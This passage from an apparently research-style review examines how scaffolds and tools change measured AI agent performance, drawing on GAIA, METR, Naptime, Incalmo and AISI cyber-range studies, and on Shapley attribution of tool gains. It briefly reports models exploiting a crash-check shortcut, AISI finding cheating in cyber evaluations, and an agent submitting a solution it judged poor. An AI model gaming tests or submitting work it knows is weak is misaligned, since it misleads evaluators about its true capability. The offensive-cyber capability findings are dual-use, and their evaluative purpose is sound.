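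Starace also reports a gap of 14 points on the 80 questions for which every combination of model and scaffold had at least one completed attempt. That gap still counts the lost runs on those questions as failures, so it gives less support to the smaller figure than it appears to. Comparing only first attempts would have been a cleaner check, because none of Opus's first attempts hit the defect, though the interval would have been wider.

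At Level 1 the same defect had the opposite effect. ReAct was Opus's best scaffold there, and the lost runs made the other two scaffolds look worse than they were. Removing those runs shrank the gap from 13 points to 3.

### The prediction about stronger models

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, reasoning that a strong model can manage with a poor setup that would hold back a weak one. If this were true, the elicitation gap would shrink as models improved, and evaluators could worry less about their scaffolds.

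A statistical test confirmed that scaffold effects differ between models. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in 10,000 times. The differences did not consistently follow Starace's prediction. With the defective runs left out, the Level 1 gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted, but the Level 2 gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

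One possible explanation is that a poor scaffold lowers performance more when the model is more capable. Another is that Opus had little room to improve on the easy questions and more room on the hard ones. Starace's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The study gives stronger evidence that the prediction failed than that the strongest Claude model gains the most. If the lost runs are counted as failures, Haiku has the largest gap of the three Claude models at both levels and Sonnet the smallest. The gaps also measure different things, because Haiku's is between the two scaffolds with identical tools, while Opus's is between a scaffold with a browser and one with a search tool. And GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the study, had the smallest Level 2 gap. It would be unwise to count on the elicitation gap shrinking, but the study is only weak evidence that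 it grows.

Starace also recorded how the agents behaved. At Level 2, ReAct agents made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, but more tool use did not mean more success. Planner-Actor-Rater agents seemed better at recovering from errors, with an average recovery rate of 57% against 38% for ReAct. But the 57% weights each model equally, and Haiku's rate of 100% comes from a single run. Without Haiku, the Planner-Actor-Rater average is 43%.

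### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

METR measures most models with two simple scaffolds of its own. Critics suspected that models would do much better with products that companies had put far more effort into, and METR addressed this common complaint with a test in February 2026.

METR's plain scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. It then takes the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start more copies of itself to plan or search through code. Both products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and each company has tuned its product for its own models.

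METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, in each case the plain scaffold that seemed to work better for the model. It then ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, changing the products slightly so that the agents could see how many tokens they had left. METR measured each agent's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates from over a hundred software tasks.

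To allow for chance, METR resampled its results and counted how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. Triframe beat Codex in 85.5%, short of the 97.5% that the usual standard for significance would require.

A tight token budget could have hidden one scaffold's advantage over another. Opus had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. METR's plot of performance against tokens used had not clearly levelled off for Opus with Claude Code, but when METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed.

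Judging from the transcripts, the products may have done no better because they are mostly for users who check on the agent as it works, and METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In one task that allowed only a limited number of queries, it used up most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

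METR looked for technical faults mainly where the products had done badly. Correcting these faults could only help the products, which strengthens the finding that they did not win. But METR thought its adaptations of the products were still rough, and that better prompting might bring moderate improvements. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might suit Codex better, though it doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon.

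METR's time horizon measure is coarse. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks should be more precise, because the results are paired by task. Still, METR's scaffold comparison is good evidence against a huge advantage for the commercial scaffolds, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

### Why the two studies differ

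Much of the difference between Starace's 28-point gap and METR's finding of no gap comes from how the studies chose what to compare and report. Starace's 28 points is the largest of ten gaps, one for each model at each level, and each of those gaps is the largest difference between any two of three scaffolds. METR made two comparisons and reported both. The small gaps for GPT-5.5 in Starace's study are consistent with METR's results.

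The baselines also differed. METR had long used and refined its plain scaffolds, while Starace's ReAct was an unmodified default with its own set of tools. A good product improves less on a baseline that is already good. The SWE-bench Pro figures from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher with Claude Code than with a standard scaffold.

The tasks may also matter. An agent writing software can do nearly everything through a shell, which every scaffold in METR's test could provide. GAIA questions depend more on finding and reading web pages, where a search tool and a browser can give quite different results. Results conflict somewhat even for similar scaffolds. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while in Starace's, Opus 4.7 did better with Planner-Actor-Rater, whose design began as an imitation of Triframe.

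No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. But both studies show that a result from one scaffold may not hold in another, so an evaluator with a single result needs to know how far it applies to other scaffolds.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tried to measure this. Their main data were 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) For each benchmark, they described the log-odds that an agent solves a task as a sum:

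log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + (model × task) + (scaffold × task) + (model × scaffold)

The task term is high for easy tasks and low for hard ones. The model term is high for a model that does well across tasks and scaffolds, and the scaffold term is high for a scaffold that helps every model. The last three terms are interactions. A model may be unusually good at certain tasks, a scaffold may suit certain tasks, and a model may work unusually well with a particular scaffold. These terms leave some chance variation unexplained.

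The next step is to estimate how much each term varies. If the model term varies a lot, models differ in a way that persists across tasks and scaffolds. If the model × scaffold term varies a lot, a model's score depends heavily on which scaffold it runs with.

Hardy and colleagues then asked how well an evaluation ranks whatever it is meant to rank. Reliability is the share of the variation between scores that reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ranking models, it is:

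reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(chance)/(t × s)]

Here V is the variance of a term, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. The scaffold and task terms do not appear, because a scaffold or task that affects every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

In a ranking of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, differences due to the model, the scaffold and their interaction all count as real. Only variation linked to tasks and chance counts as error, and using more tasks reduces that error.

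Reliability was much higher for systems than for models. Across the nine benchmarks, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. On GAIA it was 0.990 for systems and 0.318 for models, so a GAIA leaderboard ranks the tested combinations very reliably but is a poor guide to which model is better.

In Starace's results, the models' ranking changed with the scaffold. GPT-5.5 came first at Level 2 with ReAct, followed by Gemini and then Opus. Gemini overtook GPT-5.5 with planner-then-executor, and Opus came first with Planner-Actor-Rater when the defective runs were left out.

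### Why more tasks stop helping

In the formula, adding tasks shrinks every source of error except the model × scaffold term. That term sets a ceiling, which an evaluator with an endless supply of similar tasks would reach but never pass:

ceiling = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/s]

Suppose the model variance is 1 and the model × scaffold variance is 0.5. With one scaffold, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. With four scaffolds, it is 1/(1 + 0.125), or 0.89.

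The same arithmetic shows how to divide a fixed number of runs between tasks and scaffolds. If the model × task variance is also 1 and the chance variance is 3.29, the standard value on the log-odds scale, then 100 runs per model give a reliability of 0.65 with 100 tasks and one scaffold, and 0.83 with 25 tasks on each of four scaffolds.

Adding tasks would barely improve the reliability of many real benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise GAIA's reliability for models from 0.318 to only 0.325, and that of Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, from 0.148 to 0.153. No benchmark would gain more than about 0.10. On GAIA, lasting differences between models accounted for about 4% of the total variation, and the fit between model and scaffold for about 8%. With those shares, the formula gives a reliability ceiling of roughly 0.35 with one scaffold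 and 0.68 with four.

Varied tasks help when the aim is to rank models on agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

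These estimates have wide margins of error. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and most scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models was 0.15, with a 95% range from below 0.01 to 0.58. Low agreement can also mean that the models were close in ability, which would make them hard to rank with almost any test. Because the data came from existing leaderboards, Hardy and colleagues do not claim to know the effect of replacing one scaffold with another.

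Judgements of danger often depend on whether a score passes a fixed threshold, which is harder to get right than a ranking. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 15 points leaves the ranking intact but could move a dangerous model below the threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that the scores were less reliable than the rankings on all nine benchmarks, with score reliability close to zero on several.

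### What this means for a tool gain

Hardy and colleagues did not add or remove tools, so their figures do not apply directly to the gain from adding a tool. If an agent uses the same scaffold with and without a debugger, subtracting one score from the other removes whatever advantage the model has in that scaffold. But the debugger may work better in some scaffolds than in others, for instance because one cuts off long outputs that another shows in full. Neither the subtraction nor running more tasks removes that difference.

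Suppose the debugger adds 10 points on average across scaffolds, and its gain varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even with unlimited tasks, a gain measured in one scaffold will typically be about 8 points away from the average. Averaging over four scaffolds reduces the typical error to 4 points. A prediction of the gain in one scaffold based on the gain in another will typically be off by about 11 points. The value of 8 is invented, since nobody seems to have measured this variation for a range of tools, but the evidence on scaffolds gives no reason to assume it is small.

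Hardy and colleagues also estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Changing the scaffold can affect which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score much the same. Pairing is least effective when this happens, so a comparison that changes both the scaffold and the tools needs more tasks than one that changes only the tools.

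An evaluator can often test several scaffolds without adding runs. Three attempts at 86 tasks with one scaffold take 258 runs on each side of the comparison, and so does one attempt with each of three scaffolds. The second design gives a rougher estimate for any single scaffold, but it can reveal a gain that appears in only one of them. The average across scaffolds suits a forecaster who wants to know how much the tool usually adds. For misuse, the success rate in the best scaffold matters more, because an attacker can choose that scaffold. However, the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the evaluator needs to confirm it with a fresh set of runs.

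## Why the same tools help some models far more than others

A gain measured with one model may not carry over to another model or another scaffold. In Pati and colleagues' test, the same interpreter helped Claude 4.6 Sonnet far more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sonnet may be much better at using an interpreter, but gaps this large can also appear when a tool helps every model equally, provided the task has enough steps.

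### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. Its chance of success, p, is the same at every step and does not depend on how the other steps went, so it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. A tool then multiplies the odds of success at each step by 4.75, whichever model uses it. (The number is invented. It turns odds of 4 to 1 into 19 to 1, or 80% into 95%.)

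| Model | One step, without the tool | One step, with it | Whole task, without the tool | Whole task, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 67% | about 0% | 2% |
| Middling | 80% | 95% | 11% | 60% |
| Strong | 99% | 99.8% | 90% | 98% |

The tool improves the weak model's individual steps the most, but a model that fails a third of its steps almost never completes ten in a row. The strong model nearly always succeeded without the tool. Only the middling model starts at a point where better steps make a large difference to the whole task, and it gains 49 points.

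The jump comes from the shape of p¹⁰, which stays close to zero for most values of p and then rises steeply. To complete half of its tasks, a model has to succeed at 93% of its steps without the tool, but only 75% with it. Any model between those two values will go from usually failing to usually succeeding when it gets the tool, even though its success rate at each step rises much less.

A low score without the tool is therefore a poor guide to how much the tool will help. Without it, a model that succeeds at 30% of its steps and one that succeeds at 60% would both complete fewer than 1% of tasks, so a test with 100 tasks could hardly distinguish them. With the tool, the weaker model would complete 2% of tasks and the stronger one 27%.

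Which model gains most also depends on the length of the task. On a task with a single step, the tool raises the weak model's success rate by 37 percentage points, the middling model's by 15 and the strong model's by less than 1. On a task with 100 steps, the weak and middling models fail almost every time even with the tool, while the strong model's success rate rises from 37% to 81%.

The steps of a real task are rarely equally hard. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 2% of the time at the tenth, it completes about 2% of tasks. The tool in the table would raise that to 9%, but a specialist tool that always completed the hard step would raise it to 91%.

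Agents can also notice a mistake and try again. If the model gets a reliable signal when a step fails, and has three independent tries at each step, the middling model's success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 92%. But the tries are often not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary fact will lack it every time. Failures can cluster across steps for the same reason. A model might know everything it needs for 80% of tasks and nothing useful for the rest. It would succeed at 80% of steps on average, like the middling model, but it would complete 80% of tasks instead of 11%, so its success rate would have much less room to rise. The ten-step model helps explain why gains are so uneven, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting a particular gain.

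### Project Naptime

The best-known example of tools helping models unevenly is Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024) built at Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. They started from CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark in which a model must find an input that triggers a flaw in a small program. In the buffer-overflow tests, the input must overrun a fixed area of the program's memory so that the program prints a score it could not normally reach. Meta showed the model the whole program and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

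Naptime gave the models a tool for browsing source code, a Python interpreter, a debugger, and a way to submit a solution for automatic checking. It also let them reason in writing and take up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand ran each model up to 20 separate times on each problem and counted its best result.

| Model | One attempt, Meta's setup | One attempt, Naptime | 20 attempts, Meta's setup | 20 attempts, Naptime |
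|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

With 20 attempts, the two GPT models score equally poorly in Meta's setup, but added tools raise one model's score by 2 points and the other's by 80. Their starting scores of about 0.2 mostly reflect luck over many tries. Every success in Meta's setup was partial, worth half marks, and a model could get one by producing an input whose length happened to fall in a narrow range. The GPT models varied their answers more than the Gemini models, so they hit that range more often.

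The announcement said that Naptime had improved performance by "up to 20x". That figure compares a score of 1.00, which GPT-4 Turbo needed several attempts to reach, with the 0.05 that Meta had reported for a single attempt. When the number of attempts is the same with and without Naptime, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 for one attempt (about 35x) and from 0.20 to 1.00 for 20 attempts (5x). The 20x figure therefore understates the first ratio and overstates the second, although the absolute gains, 0.69 and 0.80, are similar.

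The gain also can't all be credited to the debugger, because the tools, the room for reasoning, the automatic checking and the number of steps all changed together, and Glazunov and Brand did not test them separately. The number of steps seems to matter on its own. On a harder set of tests, in which the model has to make a program crash by corrupting its memory, allowing 32 steps instead of 16 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from about 0.6 to 0.76.

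Even the wording of the prompt had a large effect. Meta's prompt did not mention that the program had a flaw to exploit, and Glazunov and Brand at first left this out too. When they added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score at 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo as well but did not report a test. The two GPT models may therefore have differed partly because only one of them inferred what the task was. The missing instructions in ClawsBench raise a similar problem.

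The memory-corruption tests had a different problem. Many of the programs had a routine check that stopped them at any unexpected character. This counted as a crash, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. After Glazunov and Brand removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Its score without Naptime, measured with the same improved crash detection, fell from 0.42 to 0.32. The gain shrank from 34 points to 23, so the shortcut had inflated the gain as well as the scores. Shortcuts are still a problem, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

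Glazunov and Brand thought that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit fully from an environment like Naptime. It has to request the right piece of source code, write a working script, run the target program and report the result. Smaller models had trouble doing all of this reliably in one run. This is another example of the ten-step problem, in which using the tools accounts for some of the steps.

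### Incalmo

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, gave models tools that automate more of the attack. They built 40 simulated company networks, each with 22 to 50 machines and some known weaknesses, and tested whether a model could get from outside a network to something valuable inside it. In such tests, models usually type their own commands into a shell. With Incalmo, the model mostly plans, choosing from five broad tasks, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine. Conventional software then carries out these tasks using standard methods, while other services record what the model has learned and suggest possible routes.

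Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo, and on 3 with a shell and a prompt that a security expert had helped to write. Success is defined leniently, as reaching at least one valuable target in at least one of five attempts. A system that worked on only 20% of attempts would meet that standard about two thirds of the time. But the model also did far better with Incalmo on stricter measures, reaching a target on all five attempts in 28 networks, compared with none for the shell setup. Over five attempts combined, it reached every target in 9 networks with Incalmo, but no more than 24% of the targets in any network with the shell setup.

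Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models on ten of the networks, and every model succeeded on 6 to 9 of them. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on more networks than large models with a shell.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower actions, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. Without access to the record-keeping and route-finding services, the models succeeded on between 1 and 5 fewer networks. In another test, they kept the five tasks but had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry them out instead of the conventional software, and it failed on all three networks tested. When the model carried out only one task and the software did the rest, it could still succeed on all three, depending on the task.

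These results suggest that the models could plan an attack of this kind but could not carry it out reliably. Their planning was also flawed. With only a shell, between 47% and 90% of the agents' actions were irrelevant to the goal. Incalmo probably helped the models decide what to do as well as do it, because a list of five sensible tasks leaves far fewer ways to waste time.

The score of 37 out of 40 also reflects how well the toolkit fitted the test. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, acknowledged that some of the tools were made with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would need new ones. The simulated networks had no defenders, and all the attacks relied on known weaknesses.

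### Tools that demand skill and tools that replace it

Naptime did little for its weakest model, while Incalmo worked with every model that Singer and colleagues tested it with. The most likely reason is that a debugger like Naptime's takes skill to use, because the model has to decide where to pause a program, what to inspect and what the values mean. With Incalmo, the model only has to choose which of five tasks to do next. Tools tend to widen the gap between strong and weak models when they take skill to use, and to narrow it when they replace skill.

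Comparing two studies is weak evidence for this, since the tasks differ and a small model from 2025 was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is somewhat stronger because both studies tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, though perhaps in different versions. With Naptime, it scored 0.26 after 20 attempts, or 0.72 with the extra sentence. With Incalmo, it succeeded on at least 6 of 10 networks.

*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled comparison, testing several kinds of tool on the same problems. Four Qwen models were given 375 faults in three online systems, each made up of many small programs, and had to identify the faulty program and the type of fault. Some tools fetched measurements, some searched the measurements for unusual patterns, and some returned a ranked list of suspects. In a separate setup, the models had only a Python interpreter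 and wrote their own analysis.

The tools that return suspects did not make the strongest model, Qwen3.7-Plus, any better at locating faults. It located 85.4% of them with Python alone and 82.8% with only those tools, although the tools cut the time per fault by more than half. We would expect this if the tools replaced a skill the model already had. In contrast, stronger models gained more from the pattern-finding tools when naming the type of fault. A model must be able to work out what unusual patterns mean for a list of them to be useful.

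A model needs some skill to use even a tool that does the skilled work for it. Three of the models diagnosed better when they had the tools that return suspects as well as the other two kinds, but the smallest, Qwen3-8B, did worse and rarely called the added tools. Luo and colleagues also found cases in which an agent received the correct diagnosis, looked at more evidence, and then switched to a different one.

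*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) isolates the help that comes from a tool's output. It gave agents a description of a problem in a program and asked them to find the function responsible. Every agent could search the program's text, and some also had tools that reported how its parts were connected. With the extra tools, a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 7.2% instead of 1.3%, one with 4 billion scored 21.4% instead of 11.4%, and one with 32 billion scored 31.4% instead of 28.9%. The smallest model had the largest relative gain and the middle one gained the most percentage points, while the largest gained least on both measures.

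Some agents in the experiment had placebo tools, which looked the same as the real ones but returned random output. The placebos did not reproduce the gain, and they made two of the small models worse, so the gain depended on the information the real tools returned. Those tools only partly made up for a model's smaller size, because the model with 4 billion weights still did worse with them than the largest model did without them.

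Tools that replace a skill a model already has can make the model perform worse. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), leading models built scaffolds for two less capable ones, partly by turning tasks into fixed rules. The weaker of the two benefited much more. The stronger one was already close to the maximum score on some tasks, where extra rules and prompts could spoil correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

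The distinction may also help explain Starace's finding that the most capable Claude model gained most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, if those scaffolds demanded skill, but that finding is fragile. Many toolsets both demand skill and replace it. Naptime's automatic checker replaced the model's own judgement of whether it had succeeded, while its debugger took a good deal of understanding to use. The only reliable way to find out which effect is larger is to test a weak model and a strong one, each with and without the tools.

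### When models catch up with the toolkit

If a toolkit replaces a skill, its benefit should shrink as models acquire that skill. This has begun to happen with Incalmo. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the custom toolkit, using only standard security software that anyone can download.

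Anthropic compared two of its models on one of these networks, a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. With ordinary tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found its target machines and stopped after concluding that its environment was too restricted. With Incalmo, it took all the data. Sonnet 4.5 got some of the data with ordinary tools because it recognised a well-known weakness and could write code to exploit it.

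Sonnet 4.5 managed this in only 2 of 5 attempts, and it still could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks tested. An evaluator who measured Incalmo's effect on Sonnet 4.5 would have found that the gain had shrunk on some networks but remained large on most.

By April 2026 the baseline had risen further. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) retested CAI, a general scaffold for security work, on Singer and colleagues' benchmark. CAI had failed on all ten networks in the original study. With Claude Opus 4.6, it captured 67 of 164 targets (41%) across eight networks, including all those on the small and medium-sized networks. A much smaller model with the same scaffold captured none. Small models had done well with Incalmo, so this fits the idea that Incalmo replaces skill a model needs when it uses a general scaffold.

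The comparison with 2025 is loose. CAI had changed between the two tests, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for the company that makes it, so some of the improvement may come from the scaffold. They also counted the targets reached, while Singer and colleagues mainly measured whether an agent reached any target. But a scaffold that had achieved nothing on these networks could now complete several of them, and better software around the model seems unlikely to account for all of that.

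AISI tests models on its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, using a fairly standard agent loop and mostly ordinary security software. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

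We can use these averages to roughly check the assumption of equal, independent steps. If every step had the same chance of success and a failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 steps would mean finishing about one attempt in five, and an average of 22 would mean finishing nearly half. Opus finished none of its ten attempts, and Mythos Preview finished three. With so few attempts, this shortfall could be chance, but we would also see it if the later steps were harder or the agents were running out of tokens.

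A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished a range that no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. A baseline can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if no model is released under a new name.

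The AI Security Institute did not run these models with a toolkit like Incalmo, so its results measure how far the baseline has risen, but not how much a toolkit would still add. In July 2026 it found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, though it warned that this gap might not hold for the latest jumps. The ranges have no active defenders, and what such results imply for real networks depends on much besides the agent's score.

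A tool that no longer helps a model on one set of tasks can still help it on harder ones. In the ten-step example, the tool helps the strong model only a little on ten-step tasks but a great deal on 100-step tasks. Evaluators who find that a toolkit no longer helps may have used tasks that were too easy to show a gain.

There may also be limits to how much of a scaffold's work a model can learn to do unaided. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained "student" models to do without a scaffold what a "teacher" model did with one. Students of the same size as the teacher never fully caught up. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a mathematical reason for the gap. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems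 that no model of the usual design can solve with only a short stretch of reasoning. This result doesn't apply to models that reason at greater length, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular toolkit will stay useful.

Other gains grow as models improve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave successive generations of models much larger token budgets than benchmarks usually allow, and repeated chances to submit an answer. At these budgets, newer models usually scored higher, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A larger token budget seems to act like a tool that takes skill to use, since a weak model can do little with ten million more tokens. Estimates made with older models may therefore understate what a larger budget or a debugger adds to a new model, and overstate what a toolkit like Incalmo adds.

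### Varying the model and the scaffold independently

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a scientific agent's performance comes from the model and how much from everything around it. They combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds and ran them more than 25,000 times in eight areas of science. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating molecules. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify unknown ions in a solution.

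Ríos-García and colleagues also gave each model separate quizzes on the knowledge and the reasoning that each scientific area requires. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the quiz results, the scientific area, the breadth of the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the area and breadth of the task for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%. They concluded that performance depends mainly on the underlying AI model.

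The 1.5% figure can't be generalized to all scaffolds, because the two tested were very similar while the three models differed greatly. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and the other had the model make the same calls in a structured format. A factor's share of the variation depends on how widely the researchers varied it and the other factors. Suppose one scaffold beats another by 10 points with every model. If the three models average 20%, 50% and 80%, the scaffold accounts for 4% of the variation between the six combinations. If they average 45%, 50% and 55%, the same 10 points account for 60%.

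This probably explains much of the conflict with Hardy and colleagues' estimate that the fit between model and scaffold accounted for more of the variation in GAIA scores than lasting differences between models did. Their data covered many models, a good number of them close in ability, and scaffolds that differed more.

Ríos-García and colleagues tried a much stronger kind of help, starting some agents with the opening steps of an earlier successful run already done. On some tasks with a known procedure, one or two such steps raised the success rate above the baseline. On tasks that required hypotheses, and in planning how to synthesise a molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Doing part of the work for an agent therefore helped most where the agent could manage the rest, as the ten-step model would suggest.

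Ríos-García and colleagues treated the tools as part of the scientific environment and gave every agent in a given task the same ones, so the study does not measure what tools add. Without the simulation software or the measuring instruments, an agent could not have done most of these tasks, and a comparison that included such agents would have credited the tools with a very large share.

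## Splitting a gain among several tools

Project Naptime added several tools at once, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. An evaluator may need to know this to decide, for instance, which tool to keep away from a model. Testing each tool separately gives misleading answers when the tools depend on each other.

Testing every combination of tools would avoid the problem, but is rarely practical. Each tool can be present or absent, so *n* tools make 2ⁿ toolsets, which is 16 for four tools and 1,048,576 for twenty. Testing every toolset for twenty tools once on each of 86 tasks would take about 90 million runs.

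### Two tools and three ways to divide the credit

Suppose an agent solves 10% of tasks with no tools, 12% with tool A, 15% with tool B and 50% with both. The two tools together add 40 percentage points.

An evaluator who adds each tool to the baseline separately credits A with 2 points and B with 5. That leaves 33 of the 40 points unexplained, because they appear only when the agent has both tools. An evaluator who starts with both tools and removes each separately finds that the score falls by 35 points without A and by 38 without B. These drops add up to 73 points, because this method counts the shared 33 points twice.

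The errors are reversed when tools duplicate each other. Suppose the agent solves 42% of tasks with A, 45% with B and 50% with both. Adding each tool on its own now credits A with 32 points and B with 35, a total of 67, although the two together add only 40. Removing each tool on its own credits A with only 5 points and B with 8. An evaluator who removed two search engines one at a time could wrongly conclude that web search hardly matters.

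Both methods are useful, though neither divides the total gain among the tools. Adding one tool to the baseline shows what someone with only the baseline would gain by obtaining it. Removing one tool from the full set shows how far success would fall if a provider cut off access to it and users kept the others.

Some researchers add components cumulatively in a fixed order. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) does this with a five-rung ladder and treats the gap between neighbouring rungs as the value of the component added there. These gaps sum to the total gain, but each depends on the order. In the first example, A is worth 2 points if added first and 35 if added second.

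### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, removes this dependence by averaging a tool's contribution over every possible order. Two tools have only two orders:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 38 |
| B, then A | 35 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18.5 | 21.5 |

The averages sum to 40, the true gain. For a set N of *n* tools, where v(S) is the success rate with toolset S, the Shapley value of tool *i* is:

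φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every toolset S that leaves out tool *i*, and |S| is the number of tools in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tools in S come before *i*. With three tools, for example, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one tool, and 1/3 when S contains both other tools.

Shapley values always sum to the total gain. Two tools that contribute equally to every toolset get equal credit, and a tool that never changes the score gets zero. These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to summarise a toolset that an evaluator has already tested, but a poor basis for predicting the effect of changing the toolset.

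In the example where the tools duplicate each other, the Shapley values are also 18.5 and 21.5. But blocking access to A would reduce an attacker's gain by 35 points in the first case and only 5 in the second. The values also depend on which tools are on the list. If a single tool adds 40 points, its Shapley value is 40, but adding an identical copy to the list cuts it to 20.

A forecaster usually wants to know how much a new tool would add to the existing ones. The Shapley values of the existing tools do not show this, because the new tool could duplicate one of them or make another more useful. Someone who had tested only tool A would have credited it with 2 points, and could not have known from that result that adding B would raise the score from 12% to 50%.

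### What component experiments have found

Exact Shapley values are feasible when there are only a few components. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, each a block of instructions in the prompt: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. One test used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer.

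| Component | Shapley value on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

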